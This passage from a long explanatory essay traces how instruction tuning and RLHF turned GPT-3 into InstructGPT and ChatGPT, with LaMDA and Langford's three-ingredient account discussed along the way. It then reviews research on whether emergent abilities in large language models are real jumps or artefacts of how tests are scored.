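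Raters judged the small InstructGPT to be as good as or better than the large GPT-3 on one set of prompts, but it was far behind on tests of ability. In HellaSwag, a model picks which of four sentences best continues a description, so guessing scores 25 per cent. The large GPT-3 scored 78 per cent and the small InstructGPT scored 55, the same as the small GPT-3 without tuning. On DROP, the small InstructGPT scored 14.7 and the large GPT-3 scored 27.5. The small InstructGPT was also much worse at translating French. Tuning had made the small model more likely to attempt the task, but had not given it the abilities the large model had learned.

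Raters may still have preferred the small model because, as the frog example suggests, a clumsy story is a better reply than more requests for stories. That can't be the whole explanation, because the small model kept its lead when GPT-3 had the good prompt. Perhaps the prompt still left much of GPT-3's ability unused, or perhaps many customers' requests didn't require much ability. Brainstorming ideas and writing short advertisements take less knowledge than the standard tests do.

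### A million examples of the wrong kind

Other researchers had already trained models to follow instructions without asking anyone to rank replies. They took public datasets for tasks such as classifying reviews or answering questions about a passage, and put a written instruction in front of each example. FLAN and T0, both from 2021, were large collections of this kind.

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, using about 900,000 examples each time, some 70 times the number of example replies the contractors wrote. Both models did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with the good prompt. But the FLAN model beat the supervised model in only 30 per cent of direct comparisons, and the T0 model in 27 per cent. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model in 78 per cent of comparisons and the T0 model in 79 per cent. More of the same data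 would probably not have helped much, since the FLAN model's scores from the reward model had stopped rising after about 400,000 examples.

The public datasets were built mainly around tasks that a program can mark automatically, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18 per cent of what customers wanted. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. The datasets were also less varied than real requests. In its announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI described the data as mostly academic and not fully representative of how people use language models.

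The comparison favours OpenAI's data. The contractors who judged the replies had also produced the examples and rankings used to train the supervised model and InstructGPT, and the test prompts came from OpenAI's customers. FLAN and T0 might well have looked better on academic tests. But the customers' prompts better reflect what a general assistant has to do, and 13,000 examples suited to that work helped more than 900,000 that weren't.

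### The models that customers used

OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers in early 2022, as it announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, explains that OpenAI did not train the large InstructGPT models it offered, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, with RLHF as the paper describes. It fine-tuned them on contractors' example replies and on model outputs that contractors had given the top mark of 7 out of 7. Many people had assumed that these were the models from the paper. This method still uses human feedback, but the model only learns to imitate the best replies and never trains against a reward model. OpenAI released text-davinci-003, its first large model for customers with full RLHF, in late November 2022.

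In *Instruction Induction*, an outside study of InstructGPT, Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022) gave models five examples of a task, such as "cat" becoming "cats", and asked them to write the instruction that would produce those results. The team then scored each instruction by whether a model could do the task from it. Instructions written by people scored 66.4, those from text-davinci-002 43.6, and those from the original GPT-3 6.5. The smaller tuned models scored between 4 and 9, hardly better than untuned models of the same size.

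The ability seems to need both size and tuning, as in the invented example where fine-tuning helps only a pretrained model. But text-davinci-002 also had a newer base model, GPT-3.5, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of tuning from that of better pretraining. GPT-3's low score also partly reflects its default behaviour. The prompt presented the task as a puzzle about a friend who had followed an instruction, and GPT-3 often wrote "The friend's output was:" where it should have written the instruction.

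## Late 2022 and 2023: why ChatGPT and GPT-4 looked like a miracle

Until late 2022, few people outside OpenAI's customers had used one of its instruction-following models. On 30 November, OpenAI put a conversational version called ChatGPT on a free web page, and a million people tried it within five days. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. By then, even some prominent researchers were saying the technology had surprised them.

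### What was new in ChatGPT

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in the same three stages as InstructGPT but added conversations to the data. OpenAI said at the release that trainers wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and that they could draw on a model's suggestions. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the InstructGPT examples, which it converted into the same format. It then took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, and generated several alternatives for trainers to rank.

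The raters' tastes influenced how ChatGPT wrote. It often began a sentence with "As a language model trained by OpenAI". In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said that nobody had explicitly put this line in, but raters had ranked it highly. OpenAI also blamed ChatGPT's wordiness partly on trainers' preference for longer answers.

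ChatGPT still stated falsehoods confidently. OpenAI attributed this partly to the example replies that human trainers wrote for the model to imitate. If a reply includes a fact that the trainer knows but the model hasn't learned, imitating it trains the model to state things it hasn't learned. Even after chat training, the wording of a prompt could also hide some of the model's ability. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT could reply that it didn't know an answer, then give it correctly when the user rephrased the question.

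ChatGPT's base model came from GPT-3.5, a series newer than GPT-3 that finished training in early 2022. AIwire (2022) reports that the series was trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021, and that OpenAI had not announced it before ChatGPT. Customers had already used a GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-002, without knowing it was one. Anyone who compared ChatGPT with the GPT-3 of 2020 could therefore easily credit the chat training with improvements that came from better pretraining.

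Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the conversational data had a big positive effect, but gave no figure. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that ChatGPT and the earlier models did not differ substantially on standard benchmarks. Leike added that the same basic models had been available to programmers for almost a year. By their account, measured ability barely changed in November 2022, but the default behaviour improved and far more people could use the model.

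### A surprise to the people who built it

Some OpenAI employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model might seem boring, according to Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an account of a betting pool in which employees guessed how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people used it in the first five days.

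Estimates of the later growth vary. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) cites an estimate of 100 million users in January. The Khaleej Times article gives more than 30 million after two months, citing two people who knew the figures. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considers the lower figure much more reliable because the higher one came from a company that estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. Even the lower figure means ChatGPT grew far faster than Instagram, which took nearly a year to reach 10 million users.

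In an interview with Kara Manke of the University of California, Berkeley, Schulman explained why the staff had been calm. GPT-4 had already finished training, so ChatGPT was the weaker of the two models they knew. They had also let 30 or 40 friends and family members try the chatbot, who liked it but didn't rave about it. Schulman attributed its success mainly to its ease of use. It may also have made up facts just rarely enough to be worth using, and users taught one another what to do with it.

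Still, releasing a chatbot to the public was not enough. Meta's BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and Meta withdrew another system, Galactica, after three days. The quality of ChatGPT's replies must have mattered too, though the staff couldn't say how much. When Heaven asked why ChatGPT had spread, Leike answered, "we don't understand."

### LaMDA, ten months earlier

Google had already built a fluent dialogue agent. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, January 2022) described a model with 137 billion parameters, pretrained on 1.56 trillion words of web pages and public dialogue. Google did not open it to the public at the time.

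Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with the model, each 14 to 30 turns long. Other workers marked whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. For example, "Me too" is a sensible reply to "I love Eurovision", but it isn't specific, because it would fit countless other remarks. The model learned to predict these marks as well as to write replies. In use, it produces several candidates, the system discards those it rates as unsafe, and the user sees the candidate with the highest value of

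3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose a bland reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.1 and a livelier one has 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. They score 3.25 and 3.9, so the system sends the livelier reply even though it is slightly less likely to make sense. The team also used the model's ratings to pick 800,000 good turns from the pretraining dialogues and fine-tuned the model to imitate them.

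LaMDA could also look things up. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its draft reply claimed that she had inspired the painter Miró, whose career came before hers. The model then wrote search queries, and the results did not support the claim. The final reply instead mentioned her background in Japanese flower arrangement and linked to a source.

Raters found 92.3 per cent of LaMDA's replies sensible, but a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70 per cent. They also found LaMDA's replies more interesting than those crowdworkers wrote for comparison, although Thoppilan and colleagues note that these workers had little training and no incentive to be interesting. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), a paper on whether a language model can be conscious, describes LaMDA's design in some detail. Researchers could read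 about such a system months before ChatGPT was released.

### Reasons to be astonished

The progress surprised experts too. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had expected anything close to a human mind to take hundreds of years. In a 2023 interview quoted by the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, he said that the accelerating progress had "completely caught me off guard". The same article quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio telling a Senate committee of his surprise at the "giant leap" made by systems like ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped lay the foundations of the field, told the BBC that GPT-4 had far more general knowledge than any person, though it reasoned less well.

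The Decoder (2023) quotes Hofstadter calling it "a deep mistake" to treat such systems as perfectly reliable authorities about the world. Still, Hofstadter found it very hard to believe that deep thinking could come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, from input to output. Wolfram gives part of an answer. The signals travel one way for each token, but every token the model writes becomes part of its next input. The model can therefore use results from earlier steps, much as a person doing long division uses the figures already on the page.

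Wolfram was astonished for a different reason. English has about 40,000 reasonably common words, which make 1.6 billion possible pairs and about 60 trillion possible triples, but the web and digitised books together contain only several hundred billion words. There are 40,000^20, or about 10^92, possible 20-word passages, which is more than the number of particles in the universe, so no program could find their probabilities by counting how often each one occurs. A model has to estimate them from regularities in the text it has seen, and Wolfram knew of no theoretical reason why a network with a few hundred billion parameters should do this well enough to write an essay. Wolfram concluded that language must be simpler than it seems, and that its regularities can be discovered.

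The release dates made the change look even faster. GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3, but people who first noticed the technology through ChatGPT saw a second large advance in less than four months. That advance was easy to miss in casual conversation. OpenAI described the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as subtle until a task becomes complex enough, in an announcement Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #4*.

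Part of the surprise came from the models' abilities rather than their presentation. Planned Obsolescence points out that by June 2022, before the public had seen ChatGPT, the best models had already scored far higher than expert forecasters had predicted on hard tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

### People who had used GPT-3

Some people who already knew the older models saw ChatGPT mainly as a better interface. In one forum discussion after the release, a commenter suggested that GPT-3 could already do almost everything ChatGPT did, with more effort from the user. Another agreed and said the main difference was public attention. A third objected that the newest model had also improved a little, based on their own test with a set of trivia questions.

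Another early user drew the opposite lesson from similar facts. They had tried to get dialogue out of the earlier models and received incoherent or superficial replies. After using ChatGPT, they concluded that they had never been good at finding prompts and that the underlying model was stronger than they had thought. They said this changed their mind more than almost any other language model had.

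Both reactions are reasonable, because the early user's results had depended on their own prompts as well as the model. But their comparison also mixed up two changes. Some of the models they had tried were GPT-3.5 models and others were not, and OpenAI had not told customers which were which.

### Langford's three ingredients

John Langford, who knew the field well, was also surprised. *An AI Miracle Malcontent*, which Langford wrote in 2023 after GPT-4 came out, describes going from seeing these systems as "really good autocomplete" to seeing a dialogue agent with significant reasoning ability. Langford was unhappy with treating the change as a miracle. If it was one, another might arrive next month or never, no evidence could make either more likely, and people couldn't prepare for anything in particular. If the change came from known ingredients, people can at least ask how much more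 of each is available and what more of it would do. Langford names three ingredients and gives a reason for each.

Text is the most abundant kind of training data. Langford guesses that the training data might amount to a million lifetimes of reading, written by a billion people. A million lifetimes is probably too high. A person who reads 250 words a minute for an hour a day over 70 years reads about 380 million words, so LaMDA's 1.56 trillion words come to roughly 4,000 lifetimes. OpenAI did not disclose the figure for GPT-4, but 4,000 lifetimes would be plenty for the argument. Langford thinks developers chose next-word prediction because a simple objective is easy to scale up. He also thinks language is suitable training data because it is the best expression of conscious thought. Language also contains details about the world.

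To absorb the text, developers used a large, deep transformer, the type of network behind all the GPT models. Langford's explanation for its success starts with attention, a way of looking things up. At each position in the text, the network computes a query, and for every token so far it computes a key and a value. All of these are lists of numbers. The better a key matches the query, the more its value counts:

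output = the sum, over tokens i, of w_i × value_i

w_i = e^(score_i) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all the tokens

The score measures how well the query matches the key. In the sentence "The frog climbed into the machine because it was tired", the query at "it" might score 2 against "frog", 1 against "machine", and low enough to ignore against everything else. The weights would then be 0.73 and 0.27, so the output would consist mostly of information about the frog. A small change in the query makes a small change in the weights, so the training algorithm can calculate which change would lower the loss. An ordinary dictionary, by contrast, returns exactly one entry, and a slightly different query returns either the same entry or an entirely different one. The arithmetic of attention also suits graphics processors, which perform many multiplications at once.

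Depth means stacking many such layers. Langford argues that the pressure to predict words well forces a deep network to develop useful abstractions. In a small experiment that fits this argument, Wolfram trained transformers on sequences of brackets in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. A network with one attention layer hardly learned the rule, but a network with two learned it after about 10 million examples. The choice of a transformer may matter less than Langford implies. Hazy Research suggests that many variants of the design might have worked, and that the transformer was the first that researchers got to work.

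Langford's remaining ingredient is a little reinforcement learning, which "awakens" a dialogue agent in a base model that is awkward to use through prompts alone. Langford uses reinforcement learning because there are many good ways to say the same thing, while imitation treats one reply as right and all others as wrong. This is only partly convincing, because an imitator given enough examples can spread its probability over several good phrasings. Imitation has a more serious problem, which Stiennon and colleagues had pointed out. The imitator must also give some probability to the bad examples in its data, whereas a reward model can score those lower. Langford was also puzzled that learning a reward from people's choices and then training on it should beat learning from the choices directly, since the extra step adds no information.

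### "2 to 3 orders of magnitude"

Langford writes that reinforcement learning improved the quality of responses by "2 to 3 orders of magnitude". The figure apparently comes from the finding that raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT to GPT-3, which is about 135 times larger, or slightly more than two orders of magnitude. Since raters preferred the smaller model, GPT-3 might have to be even larger to match it, which could justify a higher figure.

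But this is a ratio of sizes, and size is a strange unit for quality. Suppose tuning raises some score by 10 points, and a tenfold increase in a base model's size raises it by 5. Matching the tuned model would take two tenfold increases, so tuning is "worth" a factor of 100. If a tenfold increase added only 2 points, the same 10 points would be worth a factor of 100,000:

equivalent size ratio = 10^(gain from tuning ÷ gain from a tenfold increase in size)

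The ratio is largest on tasks where making a model bigger helps least. Ouyang and colleagues open their paper by observing that a bigger model is not inherently better at following a user's intent, so their comparison was bound to produce a large ratio. The difference was more modest when raters compared InstructGPT with a GPT-3 of the same size. They chose InstructGPT between five and six times as often.

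Reinforcement learning did not produce the whole gain either. A good prompt or a set of example replies had each produced roughly half of it without a reward model. LaMDA is an even clearer case, because it used no reinforcement learning at all. It learned from people's ratings by imitating good dialogue and by choosing among its own candidate replies. Thoppilan and colleagues estimate that a base model might have to be "multiple orders of magnitude" larger to match LaMDA's score for sensible replies. This is a long extrapolation from models of only three sizes, but it is the same kind of claim as Langford's.

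The work of Stiennon and colleagues is better evidence for a claim about reinforcement learning, because their small summarisation model tuned on feedback beat a model ten times its size that was trained to imitate human-written summaries. By Langford's measure, that is a gain of at least one order of magnitude, though it was shown on only one task and was partly due to longer summaries.

### The first combination?

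Ziegler and colleagues combined all three ingredients in 2019 with a 36-layer version of GPT-2, and Stiennon and colleagues did so again in 2020 with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Langford's "best guess" that InstructGPT was the first system to combine them was therefore wrong. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method follows these two studies. Ziegler and colleagues also cite work from 2019 that had applied reinforcement learning to signs of people's preferences in dialogue.

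The error matters because it means the three ingredients don't suffice. In 2019 and 2020 they produced models that wrote cheerful prose or summarised Reddit posts, but these weren't general assistants. The smallest InstructGPT attempted requests of every kind with 1.3 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as the largest summariser, so Langford couldn't answer that the earlier models were too small to count as "large". The most obvious difference is that InstructGPT's training data covered many kinds of request, while each earlier model's covered only one. Explaining the dialogue agent therefore requires at least a fourth ingredient, variety in what people ask for.

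### A recipe or an explanation

Someone could know every ingredient of GPT-4 and still not understand why predicting words should lead to a machine that explains code, just as a baker can know that flour, water, yeast and heat make bread without knowing why dough rises. Hazy Research and Wolfram both explain how such systems are built and acknowledge this gap.

The best reply is that explanation comes in degrees, and a recipe with reasons explains more than a recipe alone. Langford's reasons lead to predictions that can be tested. If depth matters because it allows abstractions to form, a network that is too shallow should fail at nested structure, as Wolfram's one-layer network did. If the knowledge comes from the internet, answers should be worse on topics people have written less about, and Langford found GPT-4 fairly solid on medicine but sketchy on fan designs for the game BattleTech.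 If tuning mostly draws on abilities that pretraining has already built, a good prompt should achieve part of the same effect without tuning, as it did for GPT-3.

These are real tests, but weak ones, because most of the results were known before Langford wrote. The list also gives no quantities, so it doesn't explain why a model of GPT-4's size should pass exams that a smaller one fails, or how much text a model needs before its conversation makes sense. OpenAI had published the method, with all three ingredients, in the InstructGPT paper in March 2022. Langford was able to use that paper, yet GPT-4 still came as a surprise a year later.

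## 2022 to 2026: whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to

Langford's ingredients don't explain why a large model passes exams that a smaller one fails. One answer, popular since 2022, is that some abilities appear only once a model is big enough. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. If they were right, every larger model might have new abilities that no list of ingredients would reveal in advance.

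### Sums that only large models could do

One of their examples is a test of adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Another is TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to elicit common falsehoods. Only the largest Gopher model, with 280 billion parameters, did better than chance, by more than 20 percentage points.

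Failure at one size could also mislead researchers about its cause. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the network's design or training objective, but Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance.

Earlier in 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues had noted in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that such sudden gains are odd given that pretraining loss falls very regularly as developers add parameters, text and computing. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit addition problems right, the 13-billion model 8 per cent, and the 175-billion model 80 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average.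 Addition makes up a tiny part of all text, so a model can get much better at it without visibly changing the average loss.

The size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3 and LaMDA scored near chance at their largest sizes, while a smaller PaLM model, with 62 billion parameters, did better, perhaps because of better training data. Their list of emergent abilities includes following instructions. In the FLAN experiments, fine-tuning on instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at 68 billion. But fine-tuning produced similar behavior in T0 with 11 billion parameters, and raters liked InstructGPT with 1.3 billion. These projects measured different things, so they don't locate a single threshold, but they show that an apparent minimum size can result from the training method.

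### Twenty tokens in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had created many of the jumps by their choice of score. An arithmetic test typically gives one point if every digit is right and nothing otherwise. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent of one another, then for an answer of L tokens:

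p(whole answer right) = p^L

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent halves the number of mistakes, and so does raising it from 90 to 95. Someone who looks only at the last column sees a model that can't do the task, then one that usually can.

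The same formula makes GPT-3's addition look less abrupt. If the answers have three digits, whole-answer scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to 22, 43 and 93 per cent for each digit. The last step is still large, but it covers a thirteenfold increase in model size. These figures are rough because real mistakes are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge.

To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when scored on whole answers. The researchers then scored the same outputs by how many tokens had to be changed, added or deleted to correct them, and the improvement became smooth.

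They also found that small models that had seemed to score zero sometimes answered correctly. A model that solves one problem in 500 has about an 82 per cent chance of getting none right on a test of 100 problems, so a short test can't distinguish a weak ability from no ability. When they added enough problems, they found that every model they tested did better than chance.

Multiple-choice tests can hide progress too. Suppose a model's probability for the right one of two answers rises from 0.40 to 0.49 and then to 0.51. Its score stays at 0 after the first rise and goes to 1 after the second, which is much smaller. A Brier score, the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the truth, would fall from 0.36 to 0.26 and then to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to Brier scores on tasks where LaMDA had seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared.

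Schaeffer and colleagues traced over 92 per cent of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, to two scores, exact match and multiple choice. This is weaker evidence than the rescoring, because researchers may use those two scores most often. They also deliberately produced "emergent" abilities in small image-recognition networks. The networks improved steadily with size at reading single handwritten digits, but appeared to jump when they earned a point only for getting a whole set right.

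Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this when they found that, on six of their BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models that still scored near chance. They objected that the improving loss didn't explain when the scores would take off. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) has since reproduced the effect on trained models, where scores jumped for answers with several parts but rose gradually for answers with one.

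### When only the whole answer counts

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, object to Schaeffer's argument on the grounds that in many practical settings the measure that matters may be all-or-nothing. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is useless, even though a digit-by-digit score would rate it highly.

Suppose it takes someone ten minutes to write the 20-token answer and one minute to check a model's attempt. If the attempt is wrong, they write the answer themselves. Their average time is

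1 + 10 × (1 − p^20) minutes

With a model that gets 80 per cent of tokens right, this comes to 10.9 minutes, so they would be faster without it. The time falls to 9.8 minutes at 90 per cent, 7.4 at 95 per cent and 2.8 at 99 per cent. The model starts to save them time somewhere between 80 and 90 per cent, although nothing inside it has changed abruptly.

Both sides can therefore be right. The threshold in usefulness is real, but a researcher who had tracked single-token accuracy could have predicted it. Schaeffer and colleagues say that which score is best depends on what people want, and that they know of no study of whether human judgement has thresholds of this kind. They also don't rule out real jumps.

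### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found thresholds that remained when the scoring method changed. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same pretraining loss did about equally well, whether that loss came from larger size or from training on more text. This helps to explain why the size thresholds varied so much, since increasing size is only one way to lower the loss.

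On eight tasks, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. A loss of 2.2 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11 per cent. Two of the four tasks were sets of exam questions, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects from history to law. The other two were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its Chinese translation.

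For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also tracked the probability that the model gave to the right option, which has no all-or-nothing step. It stayed flat until the same point. The Brier score did improve earlier, but that can happen without any learning of the answers. With four options, a model that always gives each one 25 per cent scores

(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

A model that confidently picks wrong answers scores worse than 0.75, so its score can improve just because it becomes less confident. Only a score below 0.75 shows that its predictions carry some information about the right answers, and the models scored below 0.75 only after their loss had fallen past the threshold.

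Du and colleagues found a bend in the curve. Scores are flat up to a threshold and then climb gradually, so a model just past the threshold is barely better than one just before it. The bend is still a discontinuity in the sense that matters for prediction, because the climb can't be foreseen from the long flat stretch before it.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's losses on its own code, for instance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small models can reveal about large ones, reports that later work confirmed the link between loss and ability, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. But Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results and found that task scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39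 per cent of cases.

Snell and colleagues looked for a way to see past the flat stretch. They took snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter model at different points in its training, all of them at or near chance on a task, and fine-tuned each snapshot on examples of it. The fine-tuned snapshots left chance at a higher loss than the model would have needed with a prompt alone, and the more examples they had, the earlier this happened. The team described the pattern with the formula

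E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which scores start to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are numbers fitted to the results. Setting D to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt then predicts when an untuned model will begin to succeed.

Snell and colleagues checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. For MMLU and GSM8K, the method worked using only models trained with up to about a quarter of the computing needed to reach the threshold. For two other tests, of common sense and grammar, it needed models trained with about half. The larger models already existed when the predictions were checked, but Snell and colleagues also made one real forecast, that models of Meta's LLaMA 2 type would start to solve a difficult set of programming problems at around 325 billion parameters. They couldn't test it because the largest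 LLaMA 2 model Meta had released had 70 billion.

They also don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that pretraining would have made later, or bring out something the model has already learned.

### A change inside the network

The clearest case of a sudden change comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), in which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied attention heads inside models during training. Each head performs one lookup of the kind Langford described, with its own queries, keys and values, and a layer contains several heads that run in parallel. An induction head completes patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B.

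This takes two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token into the position after it. The induction head then finds a position whose previous token matches the current one, and copies the token there. The opening of the first *Harry Potter* book contains "The Dursleys" several times, which the model reads as "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". When "urs" comes up again, the induction head finds the earlier "leys", where the first head recorded that the previous token was "urs", and makes "leys" more likely to come next. The method works for any pair of tokens, including a random pair that never occurred in training.

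Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th, where it has more text to draw on. Early in training the difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, compared with less than 1.2 times before. Induction heads formed in the same short period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump.

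The models also got much better at predicting the "leys" in repeated mentions of the Dursleys, but worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Several experiments suggest that the heads cause the improvement. Single-layer models, which can't link two heads in this way, never went through the change. When the team altered the design so that one layer was enough, single-layer models improved too, and deeper ones improved earlier than before. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models took away almost all of their in-context learning. For large models, the team could show only that the heads and the improvement appeared at about the same time, using as few as 15 snapshots. Something else that forms in the same period might cause part of the improvement.

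Without in-context learning, nobody could have turned a base model into an assistant by writing a few example turns. But induction heads can't be what changed in 2022, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 very probably had them already. Olsson and colleagues found that they formed early in training in every model they studied with more than one layer, perhaps within the first 1 or 2 per cent of training for large models.

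### Luck at the start of training

Random variation between training runs can also make an ability seem to arrive at a particular model size. Training starts from random numbers, so two models of the same size trained on the same text can turn out differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that on some tasks, training runs split into a group that largely succeeds and a group that largely fails. As models get larger, more runs fall into the successful group.

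Suppose the chance of success is 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent at four model sizes. A laboratory that can afford only one run at each size might see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. With different luck, the ability might seem to appear at the second or the fourth. Averaged over many runs, the score would rise steadily. Zhao and colleagues found the same split between successful and failed runs when they measured loss, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it.

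*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) then tracked when individual abilities appeared during training. The study used Pythia, a family of open models with many snapshots saved during training, and covered ten random starts at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers it had already seen once. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned earlier on average, but the timing varied a good deal between random starts.

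The probability of the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one snapshot and the next. Baherwani and colleagues imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later snapshot on the earlier one, changing nothing else. The earlier model could then do most of what the later one could. Two of the heads that mattered had learned to attend to the previous token and to copy from an earlier occurrence, much as in the work of Olsson and colleagues.

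They found further support in small models trained on an artificial task in which each output depends on three of 16 inputs. These models made no progress for long periods, then improved in sudden steps as their attention heads began to focus on the right inputs. When the team nudged attention towards those inputs from the start, the models learned the task smoothly and almost at once. Learning which inputs to attend to therefore appears to be the slow part. These models are tiny by current standards, and copying numbers is much simpler than explaining a joke, so the finding may not apply to every ability.

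Sudden steps like these are compatible with a smoothly falling overall loss. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that predicting text requires many separate skills, each of which a network either learns or doesn't. If the network learns thousands of skills at different times, and each affects only a few tokens, its average loss can fall smoothly. It would still fail a task that needs several of those skills until it had learned the last one.

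By late 2026, the dispute was no longer about whether all the jumps are artefacts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases but not others, because researchers have seen sharp changes in smooth measures and in the networks themselves. It says researchers do not yet know which jumps in behaviour come from a real change in how the model works.

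### The word "emergence"

Some critics accept that scores can jump but object to calling this emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) explains that in physics the word applies when a system organises itself so that a much shorter description is enough to predict it. For example, an engineer can use water's pressure and mass to predict how it flows, without following every molecule. The change doesn't have to be sudden or surprising.

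By that standard, a jump in a test score is very weak evidence of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program whose performance jumps when somebody adds the last piece it needs to work, which nobody would call emergent. They would reserve the word for cases where researchers can identify a new and simpler organisation inside the network that accounts for the ability, and they find the evidence for this incomplete so far.

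This disagreement is partly about vocabulary, and it doesn't change any of the measurements. But calling an ability "emergent" can make a description of a graph sound like an explanation of it, the same harm that "miracle" did for Langford.

Induction heads come closer to what the critics ask for, since one short rule describes what many parameters do. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a simplified transformer, just three quantities account for the formation of an induction head. The time it takes to form grows with the square of the length of the text, so doubling the length should take about four times as much training. This result predicts when a sudden change will come, though for a far simpler system than any chatbot.

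### Which jump the evidence concerns

*Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, compares the surprise at ChatGPT's release to a phase transition in the field, and says that Wei and colleagues made this idea rigorous. But Wei and colleagues' graphs compare models of different sizes and do not show what happened in November 2022. Nearly all of this research concerns measured ability, because researchers chose the tasks and usually put worked examples in the prompt. A real threshold in ability could have helped make GPT-4 surprising to people who knew GPT-3.

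The argument about whole answers concerns usefulness, which can rise sharply while ability improves smoothly. Only the early results on instruction tuning deal with default behaviour, and none of the evidence deals with public awareness. When GPT-3 was large enough to add three-digit numbers, it still answered a request for a story with more requests.

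## 2023 to 2026: how little has to be added to a base model

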